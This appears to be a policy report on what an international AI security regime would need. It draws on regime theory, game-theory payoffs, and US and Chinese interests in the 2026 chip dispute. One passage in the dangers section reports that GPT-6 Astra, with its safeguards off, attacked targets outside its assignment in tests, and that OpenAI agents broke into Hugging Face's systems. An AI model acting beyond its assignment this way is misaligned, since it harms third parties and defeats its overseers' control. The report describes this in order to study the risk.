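# What an international AI security regime would need: the state interests it must satisfy and the functions it must perform

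## What a security regime is and what makes one last

An international AI security regime is a set of rules, bodies and practices by which states limit the dangers that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses to them and to each other. The idea borrows from nuclear arms control. In spring 2023, three co-founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for very powerful AI, and the UN Secretary-General soon supported the proposal. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the search for a single body faded within a year because the problems were too varied and the geopolitics too complicated. Carnegie expected a "regime complex" to emerge instead, with several overlapping institutions that have different members and nobody in charge of the whole.

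A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Developers build one by running enormous amounts of arithmetic over data, and compute is the processing power this takes. Engineers measure compute in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition. Diplomats care about compute because chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and power, so outsiders have some chance of counting them. The finished model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. If the developer publishes the file (open weights), anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model, and states cannot recall the copies through a later agreement.

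### The dangers

Misuse of AI by people outside any government is the danger that states most plainly share. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon ranks it above war between great powers, because AI could let individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons or run campaigns of mass subversion. The evidence on biology is mixed. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic, assessing its own model, judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A randomized laboratory trial reported in 2026 tested whether AI assistance helps novices do hands-on biology and found no significant benefit, but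 it used models from mid-2025, so it offers little reassurance about the models of late 2026.

Loss of human control means that an AI system pursues goals nobody gave it, in ways its operators cannot reliably stop. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports a test relevant to both loss of control and cyber capability. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, through software those targets relied on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The attacks were simulated and the released product has the safeguards on, so these figures do not estimate how often such attacks happen in the real world. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents did break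 into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

States could also stumble into a conflict that none of them wanted. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, argues that this risk is greatest before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or beats people at most kinds of task. Until then, governments have to guess their rivals' capabilities and intentions, and they may guess wrong.

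The remaining danger is that one state gains a decisive advantage, enough to disarm or dominate the others. Fearon doubts that AI can give a state this advantage over a well-prepared nuclear power, because an attacker could not rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, randomized movements and systems cut off from any network. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government convinced that its rival is about to neutralize its deterrent has a reason to attack first, even if it is wrong. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a global security architecture that keeps rivals tolerably stable as a precondition for enjoying the benefits of AI.

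### What makes an arrangement a regime

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the standard definition of a regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge in some area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour, expressed as rights and obligations. Rules are specific requirements and prohibitions, and decision-making procedures are the prevailing ways of making collective choices. In a hypothetical AI regime, the principle might be that an uncontrolled model in any country endangers people in every country, and the norm might be that a state warns others of such a model. The rule might require the warning within a day, and under the decision-making procedure a committee could shorten that deadline to an hour.

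Krasner distinguishes regimes from agreements, which are often one-off deals. A regime makes further deals easier and involves behaviour based on more than short-run interest. On this view, the restraints that the powers observed in the Korean War were not a regime, because they followed from each side's calculations at the time and changed when those calculations did. By the same test, a bargain between Washington and Beijing to keep one model off the market would be an agreement, and it would belong to a regime only if it rested on an expectation that lasted beyond that model.

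The difference between norms and rules matters a good deal for a technology that changes monthly. If members replace rules but keep the principles and norms, they have changed something within the regime, but if they abandon the norms, they have a different regime or none. Members can therefore rewrite an outdated FLOP limit without violating the regime's norms. A regime weakens when practice drifts away from its norms. Krasner uses diplomatic immunity as an example. Spies who pose as diplomats weaken it, but they acknowledge the norm by hiding what they do. When groups acting with the Iranian government's approval seized American diplomats, Iran challenged the norm itself.

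Some scholars doubt that regimes affect how states behave. The political economist Susan Strange, whose objection Krasner reports, held that the word "regime" hides the power and interests that drive behaviour, and that these arrangements are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or perceived interest shifts. This is a serious worry for AI, where the lead can change within a year. Most of the scholars whose essays Krasner introduces, including the political scientists Robert Jervis and Robert Keohane, take the middle position that regimes can matter where states acting separately would produce a result that is worse for all of them, but are irrelevant where each state cares only about the gap between itself and its rival.

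To answer Strange's objection, a designer has to show that a regime would survive changes in power and interests after it is signed. A regime is viable if the states it depends on would join it, comply with it and remain in it. An interest here is something a state wants to protect or gain, and would refuse to join, cheat or leave rather than lose. Defection means refusing to join, cheating in secret, complying only in form, or withdrawing.

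### Jervis's conditions

Security is the hardest field in which to build a regime, because competition is sharper than in trade, mistakes are less forgivable and no state knows exactly how much security it has. Robert Jervis's 1982 article "Security Regimes" defines a security regime as the principles, rules and norms that allow nations "to be restrained in their behavior in the belief that others will reciprocate" (quoted in Tan 2013, *ASEAN at 46*). The article sets four conditions for such a regime, each of which can be applied to AI.

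The great powers must prefer a regulated environment to one in which each looks after itself. For AI, those powers are the United States and China, which develop the most capable models, and, on nuclear matters, Russia. The Carnegie Endowment saw powerful incentives against regulation, as states and leading companies compete for the economic and geopolitical rewards of AI. These incentives are an obstacle, but they don't rule out a regime, because a government that fights any rule binding it alone can still prefer rules that bind everyone to having none.

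Each power must also believe that the others share this preference, which is unusually hard to establish with AI. Tan, writing about the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), suggests that Singapore may have put off upgrading its tanks to assure Malaysia that it had no plans to attack. Malaysia could see the old tanks, but a data centre looks much the same whether it is being used to design medicines or plan cyberattacks. In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so intertwined, and often so alike, that checking on one would mean prying into a state's military and economic secrets.

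A security regime requires that no major power see expansion as its best route to security. In 1815 expansion meant taking territory. The nearest equivalent in AI is a lead so large that rivals cease to matter, and if either Washington or Beijing thinks such a lead would make it safe, a well-drafted agreement will not help. Fearon's argument matters in practice because a government that accepted it would expect much less from winning the race. But the condition concerns what leaders believe, so even a sound argument helps only if it persuades people in office.

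Finally, the powers must see unrestrained competition as harmful to them. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that racing makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security, with consequences that grow as the models do. Kreps suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer, since it would shorten the period of guesswork. But her proposal depends on transparency, and competition gives everyone a motive to hide things. Brundage has the stronger argument, at least until someone explains why competitors would disclose their work.

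The historical record suggests that great powers manage their security jointly only after a major war. *From Balance to Concert* (Jervis 1985) finds only three periods in modern history when they did so: 1815 to 1854 (in its strong form only to 1822), 1919 to 1920, and 1945 to 1946. Each followed a huge war against a state that had tried to dominate the rest, which made fighting look ruinous and left the victors with ties to one another and a common fear. *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (Deeks 2023) draws a similar conclusion about AI from experience with cyber operations. It argues that global agreement will be very hard without an international crisis, and that small groups of like-minded states are more likely to make progress. Three cases are a small sample, and a nuclear or AI crisis need not resemble the Napoleonic Wars. Still, anyone who expects a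 regime to form in calm times should be able to explain what, other than a major war, would convince states that conflict is ruinous and bring them together.

The same three cases suggest why regimes decay. Memories of the war fade, and a generation without them takes office. The defeated power comes to look less wicked. Each member remembers when it held back but overlooks when others did, so each concludes that it is giving more than its share. Designers can counter this last process by making restraint visible. Jervis counts transparency and timely warning among the factors that ease cooperation, and a state that can see what others have given up is less likely to believe that it alone is holding back.

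### When assurance is enough and when it is not

Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing. Whether exchanging assurances can keep them restrained depends on how they rank the outcomes, and game theory has two standard patterns for this ranking. In the tables below, each cell gives state A's payoff first and state B's second. The numbers are invented and run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

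Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Stag hunt:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone. The two tables differ only in that the 3 and the 4 have swapped places. A state's best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma is to race while the other holds back, but in the stag hunt it is for both to hold back.

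That small change determines what a regime has to supply. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain itself. In the stag hunt, A can expect 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, from restraint, and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint is better whenever p is above one half. A regime therefore only has to convince A that B will probably restrain itself, which hotlines, inspections and open statements of intent can do. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint yields 1 + 2p and racing yields 2 + 2p, so racing is better by exactly 1 whatever A believes about B. Even complete trust doesn't help, because A would still gain by racing while B holds back.

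States in a prisoner's dilemma will restrain themselves only if the payoffs change. One way to change them is to penalize any state that races while the other restrains itself. If the penalty is larger than 1, cheating yields less than the 3 each state gets from mutual restraint, and the game becomes a kind of stag hunt. If inspectors catch only half of the cheats, the penalty has to be larger than 2. Two states that each expect the other to race will still race, so besides enforcing the penalty, the regime must assure each state that the other will restrain itself.

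Repetition can also help sustain cooperation. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first round but loses 1 in every later round if the other state responds by racing for good, so a government that cares enough about the future will not cheat. Jervis interprets the years after 1815 this way, with each power cooperating because it expected the others to do the same. But if one successful breakout wins a decisive advantage, there may be no later rounds, and then a threat to retaliate would not deter cheating. AI may differ from trade, and from most arms control, in this respect.

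The sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) shows that states are more likely to cooperate when they gain less from exploiting others, lose less from being exploited, gain more from mutual cooperation and lose more from mutual conflict. A regime's designers can try to change each of these payoffs. For instance, defences against cyberattack and disease reduce the harm to a state that keeps the rules when another breaks them.

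Whether the United States and China face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma probably depends on the danger. Neither gains much from being the only country whose laboratories let a model escape or give a terrorist instructions for a weapon, so misuse and loss of control look like stag hunts. The pursuit of decisive advantage looks like a prisoner's dilemma. The same frontier models create both kinds of danger, so a rule about one will affect the other. A shared fear of catastrophe does not guarantee cooperation either, because, as Jervis observed, when each side knows the other cannot bear a war, each can use that knowledge to extract concessions.

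### Why states bother to build regimes

Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, used economics to explain why states would build a framework first when they could simply make deals as needed. Ronald Coase had shown that independent parties could bargain their way to an efficient outcome if a legal framework settled who was liable, information was perfect and there were no transaction costs. World politics meets none of these conditions, and Keohane argued that regimes are valuable to the extent that they make up for what is missing.

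Regimes do little about liability, but they make agreements easier to reach. States that share a negotiating framework don't have to decide again for each deal who attends and what counts as a breach. According to Keohane, a regime is worthwhile when making separate deals would take more effort than setting up a framework and making the same deals within it. This is more likely when many issues are linked, so that a decision on one affects the others. AI issues are linked in this way. A rule on chip exports affects who can train models, which affects who can inspect them and who can defend against them. A regime that covers several such issues also lets states trade a concession on one for a gain on another.

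Regimes also improve information, which is probably their more important function for security. Keohane lists ways that poor information can prevent agreements that would benefit everyone. A party that knows less than its counterpart expects a bad deal and stays away, as buyers do with a used-car dealer they don't trust. Some governments sign agreements they never intend to honour, and others sign in good faith but will be unable to comply. Self-selection is also a problem, because the states keenest to join a research-sharing scheme are those with much to gain and little to contribute, and the scheme fails without the strong states. An AI regime that gained members quickly might therefore have attracted mainly states with little to contribute.

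Reputation connects the two services. When a regime clearly defines cheating, its members can judge each other by a common standard, and a state that breaks its word on one matter damages its position in the next negotiation. Keohane compares this to the medieval exchanges, where credit ratings were a crude substitute for legal liability that nobody could enforce. But reputation restrains a government that expects to need partners later, not one that thinks it is about to win outright. Where reputation fails, sanctions have to come from member states, because the regime has no force of its own.

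A function is a job the regime does for its members that they cannot do as well alone. Keohane uses the word for the useful consequences of an activity, without suggesting that usefulness creates the activity; some government must still expect to benefit from organizing it. For AI security, the functions are information sharing, verification (gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is keeping a rule), risk reduction and coordination. The Carnegie Endowment's list for AI governance is broader and includes a fair distribution of AI's benefits. In a security regime, that is better treated as an interest of particular states, and often as a condition they set for joining.

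In Keohane's theory, a regime must also leave every essential member at least as well off as it would be outside, given the choices actually open to it. Weak states can still do badly under this condition if stronger states have narrowed their choices beforehand. Keohane also argues in *After Hegemony* that maintaining a regime is easier than creating one.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no international AI security regime exists. The United States and China have opened a dialogue and an incident channel, a group of middle powers (states with no leading AI developers of their own, but with wealth, technology or diplomatic weight that others need) has issued a declaration, and researchers have published several detailed proposals. By Krasner's test these are agreements and drafts, because no state yet restrains itself in the expectation that others will do the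 same. A designer who wants to get further has to start by asking whose interests the regime must satisfy, because members will not support a function that serves none of their interests. The next question is which functions the regime should perform. The designer can then ask who would defect and try to quantify the temptation.

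## What the United States and China would need from a regime

No regime can limit the most capable AI models unless the United States and China both join it, so a designer has to start with what those two countries would insist on. Official statements are a weak guide on their own, because a government can claim to care about AI safety without giving anything up, and it can exaggerate a demand so that it has something to concede later. Actions are better evidence when the government gives something up to take them, such as export revenue. Refusals are also better evidence, since a government that turns down an offer gives up whatever the offer contained. If statements, actions and refusals all indicate the same interest, that interest is fairly well established. If they conflict, the evidence should count for more when the government gave up more.

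### Two accounts of the same meetings

President Trump came out in favour of AI guardrails in autumn 2026, but his government's actions show that it is still determined to stay ahead. In September he and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Trump was then reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 20 November, the day after he met Xi again in Shenzhen, he announced "joint guardrails" and said of the technology his administration calls "super intelligence" that "it may be too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) points out that he did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The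 same report mentions that growing technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, so he may have had a real reason to change his mind. But the guardrails have so far only been announced, while in the week of the Shenzhen meeting his government imposed sweeping new restrictions on China's access to AI chips.

Readouts, the summaries that governments publish after they meet, need the same care. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. A longer Korean-language version, Xinhua's *中 시 주석, 트럼프 대통령과 회견* (2026), reports that Trump listed super intelligence, along with farm goods and energy, as a field for more cooperation. Neither version mentions guardrails or the understanding, described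 afterwards by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans must take part in major military decisions. Washington did not publish a readout right away, so the American account rests on what Trump and Bessent told reporters.

The evidence of shared interest is stronger for the incident channel. The White House included it in a fact sheet after the September summit, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the announcement to both governments. A designer can therefore treat the channel as something both sides want, whereas only one side has claimed that both want the guardrails.

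### What the United States would need

The best-documented American interest is keeping the lead in AI. Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads in AI "wins", and his government has given up chip sales to protect that lead. Bessent gave a different reason on 20 November, arguing that the lead of American laboratories is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that are being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Washington values the lead as protection, it might accept other protection instead, such as better defences or reliable limits on Chinese models, but a regime could offer nothing in exchange if Washington wants the lead for the sake of winning. American officials give both reasons, often in the same week, and probably hold both.

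Washington also refuses to be bound while China cheats. David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, said in September that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that he contrasted AI with the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, when the two sides could check on each other. His claim is evidence of an interest even if he is wrong about verification, which is a technical matter. If Washington accepted a working method of inspection, that would show its worry about cheating was sincere. If it found another objection instead, the worry was probably cover for wanting to race.

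There is strong evidence that companies want to protect their secrets, but less public evidence about the armed forces. The US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems. Most American frontier models are closed, and Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their products in China. An inspector who could read a model's weights or training methods could also steal them, so these companies would resist any regime that gave foreign inspectors close access. The US government is also unlikely to let Chinese officials into a defence computing centre, given that it will not let Chinese companies rent American chips in Malaysia.

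American officials also want to keep dangerous capability away from third parties. The November chip rule covers companies headquartered in 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent described a dialogue in which the two countries would guard against shared risks and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But in September he said that the United States needs more open-source models to counter China's. The third parties that American officials worry about could download those models too, so officials seem to put competing with China ahead of limiting who has the technology, at least for models they consider safe to publish.

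Revenue ranks lower still. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, and the government still licenses the H200, the second-tier AI chip of the American company Nvidia. In its release on the November rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) promises to promote American technology abroad "for legitimate commercial purposes". But Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, with the one reservation that China would then make its own. Washington could therefore accept a regime that reduced American companies' sales, but not one that took away its lead, unless that regime supplied the protection that Bessent says the lead provides.

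### What China would need

China wants advanced chips. After American rules of the early 2020s stopped sales of the best ones to China, demand rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where data centres rented computing power to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this pattern and treats the November rule as a response to it. Yet Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, which it is allowed to buy, and said that Chinese companies are building their own chips instead. He has a motive to say that China is coping badly without the best American hardware, and he added that it is "probably many years behind". Still, the low orders make more sense if Beijing wants compute without depending on a supplier that can cut it off than if it simply wants as many chips as possible. In that case, a licence to buy American chips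 is worth less to China than American negotiators may assume.

China has so far refused to slow down. Sacks, who says it has "already rejected" slowing, opposes a slowdown himself, but sources with no reason to help his case support the claim. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in September calling for slower development, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* describes a government that sees such calls as an attempt to hold China back. It also cites Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the risks that worry Americans.

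Despite this refusal, official Chinese publications acknowledge the danger. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a Chinese policy document from September, warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend". In November the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* went further and warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, but that the article did not call for slowing down.

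The most likely explanation is that China will not accept permanent second place. A pause agreed today would keep the United States ahead. If that is the objection, Beijing might reject a pause but accept a ceiling that neither country has reached, because a ceiling would let it catch up. No Chinese official has offered this in public, so it remains an inference, but China's conduct fits that of a country unwilling to come second. Its developers spread cheap open-weight models abroad, and in July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di urges the state to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI.

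China's government has an interest in political control at home that has no American counterpart. In September Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, warned that people "with ulterior motives" could use AI against China's political and ideological security. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing fears social disorder more than rogue machines. China would therefore resist any rule that gave foreigners a say in what its models may tell Chinese citizens. A regime that dealt only with dangerous capabilities would avoid that dispute.

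China's official statements repeatedly call for equal status. Xinhua's Shenzhen readout uses the formula "respect, fairness and reciprocity" for the relationship as a whole and for cooperation on drugs, migration and fraud. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, applied the idea to AI before the September summit, writing that substantive talks could begin only once the United States had shown that safety rules were equally effective for its own companies. Washington could easily accept some of this, and Bessent himself spoke on 10 November of a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity". But an arrangement that let the United States inspect China without being inspected in return would fail, even if it were called reciprocal.

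China's opposition to intrusive inspection is the least certain item on the list. On 17 November its foreign ministry called the new chip rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Among other things, the rule requires data centres outside the United States to find out whether their customers are Chinese-owned. If China objects to those questions abroad, it would presumably object more strongly to foreigners asking them inside China. But the ministry may have objected more to the denial of chips than to the questions, and China could reject inspection on an adversary's terms yet accept it if it were mutual.

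### Shared, compatible and opposed

Two states' interests are shared when both want the same outcome, compatible when they want different things and can both have them, and opposed when one can gain only at the other's expense.

| The United States wants | China wants | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| AI that stays under human control | The same | Shared |
| No AI attacks by terrorists or criminals | The same, above all for critical infrastructure | Shared |
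| No war begun by misunderstanding | The same | Shared |
| To protect company and military secrets | No intrusive inspection | Compatible |
| Revenue from older chips | More compute for now | Compatible, within limits |
| Limits on dangerous capability | Political control at home | Compatible if the regime leaves content alone |
| Recognition as the leader | Equal status | Compatible in form, opposed in substance |
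| To keep its lead | No permanent second place | Opposed |
| Proof that China is not cheating | No intrusive inspection | Opposed, unless checks can work without prying |
| To deny China the best chips | Access to the best chips | Opposed |

The United States and China share an interest in preventing AI accidents and attacks by third parties, but their common ground does not extend to what they might deliberately do to each other. Each government fears AI attacks in general and the other's AI in particular. Chen singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models when he warned that AI could "weaponize" flaws in China's critical infrastructure, and Bessent was referring to Chinese models when he warned of cyberattacks.

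The compatible interest in secrecy poses a different problem. Neither power wants outsiders in its laboratories, so they could easily agree to keep inspectors out, but that agreement would leave Sacks's complaint unresolved. A regime has to counter this interest or work around it.

### The dispute over chips

The two countries' interests conflict over the rule that the Commerce Department released on 16 November, which applies to advanced American chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world. Anyone who knows that such a data centre will give companies from the listed countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" needs a licence. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres together and that chips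 already installed can fall under it if the operator later takes on such customers. TechCrunch put the threshold at the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, a figure that appears in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) and is tiny by the standards of frontier developers. Operators with Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

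The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-based companies that meet reporting requirements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives its effective date as 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Washington sees the controls as a substitute for the verification it lacks. If nobody can check what China does with its chips, the safe course is to limit how many it has, and the resulting lead gives the United States time to react to whatever China builds. Beijing sees the same controls as proof that talk of safety hides an effort to contain China. Its commerce ministry complained that the restrictions on remote access depart from the "important consensus" of the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if Washington persists, according to Global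 Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both views are reasonable given what each side knows. Tighter controls make Beijing's view more convincing and give China a reason to conceal more, which in turn makes Washington's view more convincing.

A direct exchange of chips for Chinese restraint is hard to agree on because each side's gain depends on the other keeping its word. Let L be the security the United States loses when China gains compute, S the security it gains if China complies, and q the probability that China complies. The United States should accept only if qS is greater than L. For China, let C be the value of secure access to chips, D the cost of restraint, and r the probability that the United States cuts the supply before China has benefited. China should accept only if (1 − r)C is greater than D. With invented values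 of 5 for S and C and 2 for L and D, the exchange requires q above 0.4 and r below 0.6.

Sacks in effect tells Washington to treat q as very low. The November rule must have raised China's estimate of r, and BIS's claim that its rules have barred renting chips to Chinese companies since 2023 will have raised it further. Many companies had believed the practice lawful, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older guidance in which BIS itself advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export regulations. Buyers who learn that a purchase they thought was permitted had been forbidden all along will put little trust in promises about future purchases.

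The algebra also suggests that China would have to let someone check its compliance, which would raise q, and that the United States would have to make its export policy hard to reverse, which would lower r. China would be giving up some secrecy and the United States some freedom to change its export policy, and each has guarded these closely.

### The bargains on offer

Many advocates of cooperation propose to leave chips out of it. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University, argues for practical work on safety alongside competition (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Bessent similarly insists that the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition". A hotline can work without an agreement on chips, because warning a rival of an escaped model does not reduce either side's compute. But a limit on how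 powerful models may become would have to address chips, since they determine who could break the limit and how quickly. Even the easier subjects may be difficult to separate from chips. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* raised the possibility that the hardware dispute would affect the two governments' planned talks on AI safety.

Trump's preference for "older chips" amounts to a compromise in which China would get useful hardware, American companies would keep some revenue, and the best chips would stay out of China's reach. Supporters of tighter controls can object that large numbers of second-rate chips can do much of what first-rate ones do. Beijing can object that the arrangement formalises its second place, and Bessent's report of few H200 orders suggests that Chinese buyers are already unenthusiastic. The compromise might calm a trade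 quarrel for a year or two, but it is unlikely to secure a commitment on safety.

Amodei's essay calls for both countries to slow AI development while the United States keeps its chip restrictions to keep China from narrowing the gap. He acknowledges that worldwide pacing "will require cooperation with China" and expects a shared speed limit to be very difficult to achieve. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also recommends that the official dialogue take up pacing. Amodei's proposal, which the state-run *Global Times* called a "Cold War playbook", would require China to slow down while it is behind and accept the controls that keep it there. It offers little that China has said it wants.

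Yuyuantantian's condition would require the United States to go first by showing that its safety rules bind its own companies. Trump had long objected that such rules would let China overtake the United States, but his talk of guardrails weakens that objection, and Washington may come to want rules at home for its own reasons. A more serious problem is that Yuyuantantian offers only the possibility of "substantive discussions" in return.

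The two countries could also exchange trade concessions. China suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, where manufacturers need them, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. The wider trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* cites the economist Alicia García Herrero, who thinks China should hold off on new rare-earth controls because they would wreck the truce. Keohane's theory supports linking issues in this way, because each side can give up what it values less. But a quarrel over cars or soybeans could then shut down a channel meant for emergencies, so a designer would want to keep the emergency functions out of any such package.

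A more promising trade follows from the algebra. The November rule requires licences for rented computing power rather than banning it, so Washington could grant them in stages as China accepted checks on how it used the power. Renting suits this trade because the supplier can cut off access, whereas it cannot take back chips already in China. China would object that it is trying to escape dependence on a supply its rival can switch off, and that checking only Chinese users denies it equal status. An American critic would add that cutting off access does not delete models already trained. Small stages would reduce these risks but not remove them. If neither side can gain much by cheating at any one stage, q and r matter less, and both sides learn something about them as they go.

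### Who speaks for each state

Neither Washington nor Beijing is a single actor, though this report has so far treated them as if they were. The Commerce Department issued the American chip rule, but the first sentence of its release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not normally distance themselves from their own rules in this way. WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule at all. On 20 November, Bessent played down his differences with Lutnick and said everyone was following the president's instructions.

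Neither department consistently favors or opposes cooperation. Bessent pressed for the incident channel and promoted the dialogue, but his department also directed the rule that angered China. Lutnick wanted to sell chips, which Beijing would welcome, but that does not make him an advocate of AI safety. A politically sustainable American position is therefore likely to resemble Bessent's, which is to talk about accidents while conceding nothing on hardware.

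Congress may narrow that position further. Democrats have signalled that they will push for strict enforcement of chip controls when the new Congress takes office in January, and Trump has two years left in his term. In the bargain above, r is high partly because no president can promise what Congress or a successor will do.

American companies' positions differ according to what they sell. Nvidia, which sells chips, has generally favoured some exports to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls. Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access to models, support an American lead and also want cooperation on safety. The controls hold back the model companies' Chinese rivals and deprive Nvidia of customers, so neither side's advice should be treated as disinterested.

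Chen Hong of East China Normal University attributed the US rule on AI chips to "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles" in an interview for Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. If Chinese officials agree with him, they have a reason to court Trump personally and wait for the balance among US factions to shift. They also have less reason to sign an agreement that a different faction could undo.

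China's divisions are harder to document because its ministries do not criticize each other in public, but their mandates differ. The Ministry of State Security looks for threats, and its head treats foreign models as a threat. The commerce ministry is responsible for trade and chip supply, and its statement of 17 November put a request that Washington return to consultation ahead of any threat. If China accepted inspections in return for chips, the Ministry of State Security would have to tolerate the inspectors, while the chips would mainly serve the commerce ministry's goals.

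Opinion varies more outside the ministries. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, published an interview headlined *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry*, in which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences made safety the top priority (China Daily, 2026). By contrast, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which would take it closer to the intelligence explosion that the Party journal *Qiushi* warned about. A Chinese official who wanted to argue for limits could now cite *Qiushi*, though none of this amounts to an organised lobby for restraint.

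### Russia

Russia matters to an AI regime mainly because of its nuclear weapons. It is not a leading developer of AI, and the American chip rule covers Russian companies as well as Chinese ones. Its standing as a great power depends heavily on an arsenal that no rival can destroy in a first strike. Russia therefore needs assurance that AI will never make that arsenal vulnerable, for instance by finding its submarines and mobile missiles or disrupting the orders to launch. Fearon doubts that AI could do this to a well-prepared nuclear power, but Russia has to plan for the possibility that he is wrong.

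There is little direct evidence from 2026 of what Russia would accept. President Putin met Trump and Xi together in Shenzhen, the first meeting of the three, and WGCU reports that they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Russia also joined China's new AI organisation as a founding member, which shows where it expects to find partners but little about the terms it would accept. A regime could start work on frontier models without Russia, but it would need Russia's participation to promise credibly that AI will not interfere with nuclear deterrence. Russia would have little reason to join a regime that dealt only with commercial models.

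## What middle powers would need

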